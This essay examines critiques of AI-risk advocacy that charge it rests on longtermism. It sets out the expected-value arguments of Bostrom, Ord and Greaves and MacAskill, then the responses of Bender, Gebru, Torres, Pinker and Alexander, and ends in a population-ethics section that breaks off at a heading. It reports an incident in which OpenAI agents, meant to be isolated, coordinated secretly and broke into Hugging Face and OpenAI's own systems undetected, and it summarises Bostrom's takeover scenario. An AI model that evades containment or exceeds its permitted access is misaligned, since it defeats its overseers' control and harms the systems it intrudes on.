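# The longtermism critique of AI-risk advocacy: what it claims and what follows if its target is contested

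## Longtermism and the argument from vast future populations

AI-risk advocacy is public campaigning on the claim that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Campaigners typically call for slowing, pausing or banning the development of more capable AI systems. Several prominent critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, say that these campaigns rest on longtermism, a position in moral philosophy about how much weight present decisions should give the distant future. In September 2026 the Trump administration took up a related charge against effective altruism, the movement most closely associated with longtermism. Both charges concern an argument that philosophers had worked out in some detail well before anyone campaigned on AI.

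### The terms

In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) define longtermism roughly as the position that making the long-term future go better is "a key moral priority of our time". Long-term here means thousands or even millions of years, whereas people planning for climate change or pensions usually look ahead decades, or perhaps a century. The definition is fairly modest, since it allows for other key priorities.

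Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important choices we face today. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill claim that in these choices, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years after the decision. The thesis is comparative, and Greaves and MacAskill say that near-term benefits need not be small in absolute terms. A 2019 draft of the paper was blunter: "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers." That sentence does not appear in the main text of the 2021 version.

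An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) contrasts such risks with "endurable" ones, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. He calls both extremely horrible, but they are not existential because humanity could eventually recover from them. The definition also covers some outcomes in which humanity survives, such as life under a tyranny that people can never remove.

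Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of five lives, even though the actual result will be either fifty or none.

Two views about population come up throughout the debate. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so adding happy people makes it better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss.

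Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, and only part of it is longtermist. Much of its early work concerned global poverty. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members had pledged more than $1.5 billion to charities by the time Andy Fitch interviewed him for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. By then Ord's research had moved from poverty to risks that threaten humanity's future. Other effective altruists still give mainly to causes such as malaria nets, which longtermists use as a benchmark in their own calculations.

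### The steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. People who will live in the future count as much as people alive now.
2. There could be vastly many of them.
3. Some things people do today change whether those future people exist.
4. One should choose the act with the highest expected value.
5. So even a very small cut in the risk of extinction outweighs most of the good one could do in the present.

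Giving future people equal weight implies that a life does not matter less merely because it comes later. Economists call discounting later lives for that reason alone pure time preference. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of it would defeat their argument, because the discount compounds. At 1 per cent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today. They report that moral philosophers almost unanimously favour a rate of zero. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of discounting specialists, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

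Giving people equal moral weight whenever they live is not enough to reach the conclusion. Someone can believe that a person born in the year 3000 will matter fully, and also that nobody suffers a loss if that person is never born. Treating extinction as the loss of trillions of lives requires the total view or something close to it, and the simple form of the argument assumes such a view.

The claim about present acts is hard to establish because most of what people do has no predictable lasting effect. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis, and agree that it is true of some decisions. They respond by looking for persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are extremely unlikely to evolve a second time. Humanity's continued existence is also persistent,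 though less securely so. If the world could enter either state within the foreseeable future, an act that changes the odds has lasting effects. The argument therefore only has to assume that future lives will on average be well worth living, without forecasting how people will live in the year 100,000.

### The numbers

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and simulating one human mind takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. That allows 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ every second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person,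 he also assumed ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who accepts the total view should put safety far ahead of speed, although such figures seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the value that extinction would lose. Since 1 per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

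Bostrom also considers the question from a person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see space settled, sudden extinction would take about forty years of life from each living person on average. He calls preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern", in the same range as world poverty or disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, speed also matters, because those who die waiting miss those benefits. So even in the argument's founding text, the conclusion about delay depends on whose welfare counts.

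His later paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), contains the calculation that people repeat most often, and it starts from a much smaller future. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for another billion years, each for about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, with no space settlement and no digital minds. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, treat 10¹⁶ as a typical lower-end estimate. Now suppose that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and

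10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

By this calculation, the project is worth as much as saving a hundred million people. It has a one in a hundred million chance of making any difference to humanity's survival, and if it does, it secures ten million billion lives. The arithmetic alone does not show that this prospect is as good as rescuing a hundred million people for certain. That equivalence comes from the instruction to maximise expected value.

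Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future beings to show that their result does not depend on a single very large number. Their main estimate is 10²⁴. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, assumes a one-in-a-billion chance that humans settle the Solar System and no chance of digital minds or wider settlement. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, counts only ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years, roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts.

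The largest scenario that a person does not rule out tends to determine the expected number of future people. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the total. But a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans will fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives, which outweighs everything else. This is why Greaves and MacAskill consider the smaller estimates.

They use malaria nets as the near-term benchmark, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows their far-future results in additional lives (or the equivalent in value) per $100 spent.

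| Use of the money | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, costs to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the restricted column, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, further asteroid detection falls far below the nets and pandemic spending falls slightly below them. The asteroid survey does twice as well as the nets, but NASA has already tracked most of what it set out to find. Only AI spending still does far better than the nets, by a factor of about four thousand. These estimates therefore push a longtermist who wants to avoid speculation about galaxies towards AI.

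Yet the AI row has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety work achieves. They assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent catastrophe in 1 per cent of the cases where it would otherwise occur. If both figures are instead 0.001 per cent, then on the restricted estimate $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on nets. They consider that combination unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious. They also say that neglect is crucial to the argument, because their calculations concern the next dollar spent at a time when, by their count, only one major foundation made AI risk a key focus.

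### How AI became the leading case

A vast future population makes preventing extinction more valuable by the same factor, whatever the cause. It can make asteroid defence look better than malaria nets, but showing that AI is more urgent than asteroids requires separate claims about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it. Two books were the main sources of those claims.

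Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic account of how a machine might take control from humanity. Engineers build a machine with roughly human abilities. It designs better versions of itself and soon far exceeds people in almost every domain. Whatever its goal, more resources would help it reach that goal and interference would hinder it, so it has a reason to take control and to remove or suppress the humans who might stop it. In Bostrom's toy example, the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good had raised versions of this worry decades earlier, but the book joined it to the existing argument about humanity's lost potential.

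Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) estimated the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six. As AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported, he gave nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each and ranked unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, as the greatest risk. He put the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten and the risk from asteroids and comets at one in a million. Anyone who accepts those odds and multiplies each by the same vast future will rank AI first.

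Ord's estimates are his own judgments, however, and he told readers not to take them as completely objective or precise. In a passage that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reproduces, he says their purpose is "to show the right order of magnitude". Greaves and MacAskill make their argument with a probability a hundred times lower than his, but they too rely on expert opinion, including a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent.

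AI also appealed to longtermists for a philosophical reason. An asteroid that kills everyone leaves no population behind, so its badness for the far future depends on counting people who will never exist. An AI takeover might leave a very large population, perhaps of humans under a dictator whose power the machines make permanent, or of digital beings whose welfare matters. On most moral theories, it matters how well those lives go. Greaves and MacAskill use this to argue that strong longtermism holds even if one gives up the total view. But their argument covers only some scenarios, and it does not obviously cover the one campaigners most often present to the public, in which everybody dies.

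### Ord's other grounds

*The Precipice* gives several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe besides the number of future people. Ord points out that such a catastrophe could kill everyone now living. He also argues that earlier generations built up knowledge and institutions and handed them on, and that people today can reciprocate only by passing them to later generations. Extinction would end every language, tradition and body of poetry. He suggests, too, that one can judge humanity as a whole by its virtues, and that a civilisation that gambles with its own survival lacks prudence and patience. And if there is no life elsewhere, what happens on Earth may have a cosmic significance that it would otherwise lack.

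These grounds depend little, if at all, on how many people will live in the future. The deaths of people now alive would matter even if nobody came after them, and while the debt to one's ancestors requires some successors, a few million would serve as well as 10¹⁶. These considerations can show that extinction would be terrible and that preventing it deserves serious effort, but they leave open how much effort, and what should be given up for it. The claim that reducing the risk by one hundred-millionth outweighs nearly any present good rests only on the vast number of possible future people.

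### Where the argument can be contested

Someone who rejects the conclusion can dispute the argument at four points. One is the total view's claim about who counts, since many person-affecting views exclude the unborn trillions. Another is how many people there will be, which is partly an empirical question. The expected value is far smaller if the future is likely to be short or if nobody can do much to secure it.

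Small probabilities would raise a separate problem even if every figure were right. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Philosophers call the implication that one should take such gambles fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism does not defeat their case, but they list it among its weakest points, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and the worry that no one has any idea what the long-run effects will be.

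The claim that an outcome would be best does not entail that one must bring it about, so Greaves and MacAskill supply a separate argument to connect the two. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral prohibition applies. They have in mind decisions about how a society or a donor should spend money and which career a graduate should choose. A donor who funds AI safety instead of malaria nets breaks no promise and attacks nobody, although some people will go without nets. The critics' most serious accusations concern what happens when powerful people apply the same reasoning to decisions that do not meet those conditions.

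## What Bender, Gebru, Torres and other critics charge

### The statement of March 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google. All four had worked on the 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper, whose title became the best-known phrase in criticism of language models. The phrase describes a system that strings words together based on patterns in its training text, without reference to their meaning.

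They agreed with parts of the letter. They had already recommended watermarks and other ways to tell synthetic media from real media, and they too thought unelected technology leaders should not make the big decisions. But they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed these points. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and described such hypothetical risks as "the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms" of systems already in use.

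Philosophers define longtermism differently. Greaves and MacAskill compare an act's far-future benefits with its near-term benefits, and someone could accept their thesis and still think exploiting workers is a serious wrong. Gebru and her co-authors characterise longtermism by what its adherents overlook, so their charge is partly about how a movement behaves, and no argument about the moral weight of unborn people would settle it. They come closer to the philosophers' subject when they describe the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, generally aligned with a vision in which enhanced posthumans colonise space and create trillions of digital people.

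The letter, they say, addresses none of three harms that AI systems do now:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms.
- Synthetic media spread rapidly, reproducing systems of oppression and endangering the information people rely on.
- Power collects in a few hands, which worsens social inequality.

Gebru and her co-authors ask for regulation that enforces transparency. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. Builders should be accountable for their products' outputs. DAIR's summary of the statement adds protection against exploitative labour practices. They also want the people most affected by these systems to have a say, such as immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers with post-traumatic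 stress from filtering a model's outputs, and artists whose work companies have taken.

The four still want regulation to constrain the companies. They deny that the race towards larger systems is inevitable and attribute it to decisions "driven by the profit motive". Disclosure rules and liability for outputs could well slow a company down. The four disagreed with the institute mostly about why companies should be restrained and who would be in charge of restraining them.

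### Bender's case since then

Bender has argued much of her later case with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR. In August 2023 they published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*, and their book *The AI Con* followed in 2025. *Media*, Bender's running list of her publications and interviews, includes excerpts from the book about the hidden labour behind AI products, government officials who let chatbots do their jobs badly, and the "myth" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task that a person can. Bender and Hanna treat people who predict catastrophe and people who predict abundance as sources of the same hype, because both tell the public that immensely powerful machines are coming.

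Bender's work in 2026 has moved further from the subject of extinction. In January she and Nanna Inie published an essay on how people talk about AI. In her February lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender 2026), she listed six ways in which the development and sale of AI dehumanise people, and longtermism is not one of them. The six include describing minds as computers, software that claims to read a person's character from their appearance, and "ghost work", the poorly paid labour that automated products depend on. She advised scholars to speak up about environmental damage and exploitative labour and to resist calls to use AI in their teaching. Someone could accept all of this advice and still believe that the distant future matters enormously.

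### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They mainly criticize the attempt to build AGI, and they present campaigns against extinction as closely related to it, although the two seem opposed. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven sets of beliefs. Transhumanists want people to enhance themselves through technology. Extropians and cosmists look forward to posthuman minds that spread through space, while singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism.

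The critics trace longtermism back to eugenics through transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that they divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Its adherents wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. But his link to the transhumanist movement is indirect. Globaia, in a reader's guide to the paper, dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, about three decades later.

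Gebru and Torres also cite present-day evidence. The seven communities overlap, and figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk belong to several. All seven expect either paradise or doom. According to Jaiswal, the paper also quotes discriminatory remarks by leading members and documents support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, along with a preoccupation with IQ that goes back to the early eugenicists. Current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, which Gebru and Torres say has motivated much of the work on AGI.

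The paper also contains an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. An engineer can test a product against the job it is meant to do. Nobody can specify the jobs of a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can design tests that show where it is safe to use. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build well-defined systems with a limited scope. Their conclusion is close to that of campaigners who want to ban the development of superintelligence, but they do not assume that such a machine is possible.

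### When an origin counts as evidence

The claim that worry about AI risk comes from a bad ideology is weak if it means only that some worried people hold ugly views. The stronger version is that a small, rich and closely connected community believed in godlike machines long before there was any evidence for them, and would have kept believing whatever the evidence. If so, outsiders learn nothing about the risk from that community's alarm.

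Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from. But an origin can matter when other people rely on the believers' word. How much a group's belief should move anyone else depends on a ratio:

P(the group believes AI is dangerous, if it is) ÷ P(the group believes this, if it is not).

If the group would believe AI is dangerous whether or not it is, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the group's belief is not evidence either way. Someone who put the risk at 2 per cent before hearing from the group should still put it at 2 per cent afterwards. To lower that estimate, a critic would have to show that the group tends to believe false things, or give some other reason to think AI is safe.

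Much of the case for AI risk rests on trusting people's judgment, including Ord's estimates and the expert opinion that Greaves and MacAskill rely on. Gebru and Torres's history gives readers a reason to discount such estimates when they come from inside the community. The argument has less force against a survey of several hundred AI researchers, unless most of them belong to the community too. It has even less against Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worried about machines taking control before most of the seven movements existed. It does not apply to records of what AI systems have done.

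A different objection is that eugenic ideas survive in what longtermists believe now. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks does include "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones, although he expected other developments to overtake such a slow process. This criticism of longtermism's content gives readers a reason to distrust what some longtermists consider a good future, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can control a powerful AI system.

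Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects to the grouping. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. They share background assumptions, for instance that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to American Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and equal laws, but nobody would infer that they have the same programme. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism or settling space.

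Gebru and Torres anticipate part of this objection, acknowledging that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views and saying that their claim is about which ideologies drive the race. Brennan's objection therefore works better against Torres's popular writing, which in Brennan's view treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Torres, a former longtermist, has also written that effective altruists and their accelerationist opponents have "more or less identical" visions of the future, as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page notes. That may be true of some leading figures in both camps, but not of someone who fears for their children and has no view about space.

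The claim that these movements' philosophy drives the race to AGI would fail if companies with no ties to them pursued AGI just as eagerly for ordinary commercial reasons. Gebru and her co-authors themselves attributed the race to profit in 2023. Both explanations could be partly right, if believers started the laboratories and investors then scaled them up, but the philosophy would matter less if profit explained most of the race.

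### What critics say the warnings do

Critics make four further claims, all about the effects of the warnings. Each could be true even if AI really might kill everyone.

One charge is that the warnings distract from harms happening now. Legislators and journalists have limited time, and a letter from famous signatories about imaginary minds can take up weeks that might have gone to stolen wages or wrongful arrests. The charge would be false if press coverage of present harms, and laws against them, held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased.

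Critics charge that worry about AI catastrophe excuses harm, both in theory and in practice. On the theoretical side, Torres asks what could be off limits if the end is paradise and the ends can justify the means. Longtermists can answer that some moral limits hold however large the future is, but this answer succeeds only if those limits actually constrain what longtermists do. The practical charge is that AI companies use the language of safety to escape blame. Gebru and Torres argue that a company that presents itself as humanity's protector can keep releasing unsafe products while it gathers more power. One could test this by checking whether the companies that talk most about catastrophe treat their workers and users worse than other companies do.

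Critics also charge that talk of extinction is good advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) gives the most developed version in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype is short-lived, because a product eventually arrives or fails to. In what he calls deep hype, promoters place the transformation in an undefined future, where nobody can check it, and investment and attention continue in the meantime. Vagueness helps the promoters, because investors can read their own hopes into a technology that has no fixed use. Investors who say they are protecting humanity can also present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. He considers longtermism part of this programme.

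Warnings that cost a company money count against the theory that AI-risk warnings are advertising. Singal reported in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI decided in late September 2026 not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. A determined critic could call that marketing too, but should then explain what a company that feared its own product would do differently. The theory also does little to explain campaigners who have no product and want a ban. Even a warning that is advertising can be accurate, just as a car maker that boasts of a dangerous top speed may be telling the truth.

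The remaining complaint is about legitimacy: a small group decides for everyone. Even if their forecast were correct, a few donors and executives would not be entitled to choose how much risk everyone else runs, or which risks governments attend to. Torres has objected to longtermists' presence in governments, foreign-policy circles and the United Nations. Brennan replies that every social movement raises money and courts influential people. That is a fair answer to any suggestion of conspiracy, but few movements can draw on tens of billions of dollars. The complaint would be much weaker if campaigners proposed to leave the decision to elected legislatures and if the people most exposed to AI wanted similar limits.

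### Whether the danger is imaginary

The remaining claim, in its strongest form, is that language models produce plausible text from patterns in other text, and that nothing in that process gives them knowledge of the world or goals of their own. On this view, people who think otherwise are projecting a mind onto the output, and warnings about an AI takeover therefore describe something that nobody is building.

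Bender defended the core of this view before ChatGPT existed. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to impersonate one of them from the patterns in their messages. Then the other, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it has no useful reply. Bender told TIME in 2023 that anyone who expects a system to learn what is not in its training data is "expecting magic". She later debated whether chatbots really understand at the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* event. Her opponent was OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who had claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4.

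This objection is independent of longtermism because it concerns how likely extinction is, not how bad it would be. A longtermist who accepted Bender's view of machines could remain a longtermist and focus on pandemics instead. Torres rejects longtermism but, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and believes that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" than to save humanity from it. Torres and Bender agree about longtermism but appear to disagree about whether advanced technology threatens human survival. Critics who quote the two together are combining positions that need different evidence.

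There is now a good deal of evidence against the view that language models can do little beyond imitating text. In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Singal writes that they found ways to communicate and coordinate that the company had not anticipated, also got into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and went undetected until Hugging Face raised the alarm.

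Bender could still be right about meaning, and the agents may have understood nothing, in whatever sense she intends. But a break-in requires commands that work on a real computer, and the agents' commands worked. The danger campaigners describe depends on what systems can do, so a lack of understanding would be little comfort if the systems could do harm without it.

In the 2023 statement, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors also warned that talk of machine minds "misattributes agency", since accountability lies with the builders. The incident supports this point too, because OpenAI ran the agents and failed to contain them, which headlines about rogue AI can obscure. The intrusion does not show that AI will probably kill everyone. Destroying humanity is much harder than breaking into a company's servers, and people contained these agents once they knew about them.

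### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also rejects the extinction scenario, but from a very different position, as a prominent defender of technological progress. He expressed his doubts about AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and set out his arguments in an open letter in the magazine *Quillette*.

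One of Pinker's arguments, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker says that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, he also thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and that Bostrom's paperclip example assumes a system that madly pursues one goal.

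Alexander answers the point about intelligence mainly by citing AI's track record. He says that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way and that the same process will soon produce further models. He lists occasions from 2019 onwards when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, and notes that later models passed the tests earlier ones had failed. He also cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He argues that "intelligent" may be vague in close cases, but so is "big", and a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

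This is a strong reply to anyone who expected progress to stop at a particular model, and Pinker has conceded that he underestimated what language models would do. It is weaker as a forecast. Alexander admits that progress will level off eventually, and says only that nobody has a good argument for why it should do so below human level. A higher score also doesn't remove the need for experiments, since a machine could know far more than any person and still have to wait weeks for a cell culture to grow.

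Pinker's distinction between intelligence and dominance needs a separate answer, which Bostrom had already given. Bostrom argued that a machine would take control only because doing so would serve whatever other goal it had, so his argument never assumed a desire to dominate. To refute him, Pinker would have to show that capable systems can pursue their goals without that incentive.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker adds that its authors named 2027, then about six weeks away, as their most likely year, although the killing in the quoted passage takes place in mid-2030. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

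Pinker and Alexander are closer on present dangers than the tone of their exchange suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and was surprised by how recklessly companies released their products. He remarks, much as Gebru and Torres do, that many of the people driving the race come from the community that warned about it. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, while Alexander favours more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development.

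## Whether people who may never exist count

Bender and Pinker question how likely an AI catastrophe is. How bad extinction would be is a separate question, and most of the disagreement about it is over whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Philosophers in the field of population ethics had debated this for decades before anyone applied the answer to AI.

### Making happy people

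On the total view, people who may never exist count. Roberts (2016) explains in *Modal Ethics Part II* that it makes no difference on this view whose welfare goes up. Suppose a couple can either raise their daughter's lifetime welfare by 50 units or have a second child whose whole life will contain 50 units. If nobody else is affected, the two options are equally good on the total view.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarians who reason this way have misunderstood their own theory. When a couple has a happy child, the child is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before. Apart from the pleasure the child brings to other people, which Narveson treats as a separate, indirect effect, nobody is better off. The couple therefore had no moral reason to have the child.

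Narveson illustrates the mistake with a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness is about to rise because a city of very happy Martians will join the country. If ten Fervians each have a happiness of 1 and ten Martians each have 3, the average rises from 1 to 2, but no Fervian is any happier. The same goes for duties. People should keep their promises, but nobody thinks they must therefore make as many promises as possible. When the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart said that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones, Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste.

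Narveson later put his view in a sentence that Broome (2005) quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. He thinks it is the most common intuition on the subject and says he shares it.

But Broome shows that the intuition, in its simple form, leads to a contradiction. Suppose a couple could stay childless, have a child with a good life, or have the same child with a much better life. If adding the child makes the world neither better nor worse, then staying childless is exactly as good as either of the other outcomes. Those two outcomes must then be equally good, but the one in which the child has a much better life is clearly better.

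There are at least two ways to repair the intuition. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, restricts it, so that creating someone is neutral only if no available outcome would have been better still for that person. The philosopher Kieran Setiya instead says that having a child and staying childless are "on a par", which is looser than being equal. Being a poet may be on a par with being a philosopher at either of two salaries, even though the higher salary makes being a philosopher better. Because parity doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next, the contradiction disappears, but so does a tidy ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

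### Miserable children

Suppose the couple's child would have a painful disease and a life worse than no life at all. Almost everyone thinks the couple has a strong reason not to have that child, yet many people also think the couple has no such reason to have a happy one. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends this pair of judgments, which philosophers call the procreation asymmetry. If the miserable life is worth −50 and the happy life +50, both numbers count under the total view, but only the −50 counts under the asymmetry.

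This is awkward for a person-affecting view, because if nobody can be better off for having come into existence, it seems that nobody can be worse off for it either. Narveson answered that a couple who have the miserable child break the duty not to inflict suffering on anyone, because someone then suffers. On his account, even if everyone has a duty to make others as happy as possible, a couple who don't have the happy child don't break it, because there is nobody they have failed to make happy.

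Roberts's defence is more elaborate and concedes much more to the other side. She grants that merely possible people matter for their own sakes, and that a happy life would benefit them. But she holds that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. On her view, the miserable child's loss counts because the child exists in the world where it suffers that loss, while the happy child's loss, if one can call it that, has no moral weight because it occurs in a world where the child never exists.

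Roberts is answering the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who argues that if the miserable child's interest in not existing counts, the happy child's interest in existing should count too. She says he assumes, without showing it, that every loss has the same significance wherever it occurs. Her distinction fits the ordinary belief that people needn't have children but must do well by the ones they have. A supporter of McMahan could fairly reply that her distinction restates the asymmetry more than it explains it.

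The asymmetry also implies that extinction would be better than any long future, at least as far as future people are concerned, which few of its defenders would welcome. Any long future will include some lives that are not worth living. If those lives count against the future and happy ones count for nothing, even one miserable life in a million makes survival worse than extinction. Roberts herself finds it highly implausible that extinction would be better than a future of happy people. To use the asymmetry against longtermism, a critic therefore has to let happy lives offset miserable ones but add nothing more, which is hard to justify.

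### A different child

Person-affecting views have another difficulty, which the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made famous as the non-identity problem. In Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, a woman called Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and live to forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a child without the disease, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait.

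But the child Clare conceives in two months will be a different child from the one she would conceive now. Waiting does nothing for the first child, who would never exist, and forty years of life may be well worth having. So conceiving now makes nobody worse off, and a strict person-affecting view can't explain why she should wait.

Public policy raises the same problem on a larger scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's example of a community that uses up its resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the more careful policy, so nobody can complain that the community made them worse off. Much of the damage from climate change follows the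 same pattern. A critic who rejects longtermism on the grounds that what happens to people who may never exist doesn't matter may therefore lose the case for cutting emissions to protect people in the twenty-third century.

A person-affecting theorist can widen the view to cover these cases by holding that if someone is going to exist either way, it is better that they be well off, whoever they turn out to be. On this wider view, Clare should wait and the community should conserve its resources. But the change makes no difference to how the view judges extinction, because nobody exists afterwards to be well or badly off. The non-identity problem therefore counts against the narrowest person-affecting views, but it does not by itself show that the trillions of people who may never be born should count.

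### The repugnant conclusion

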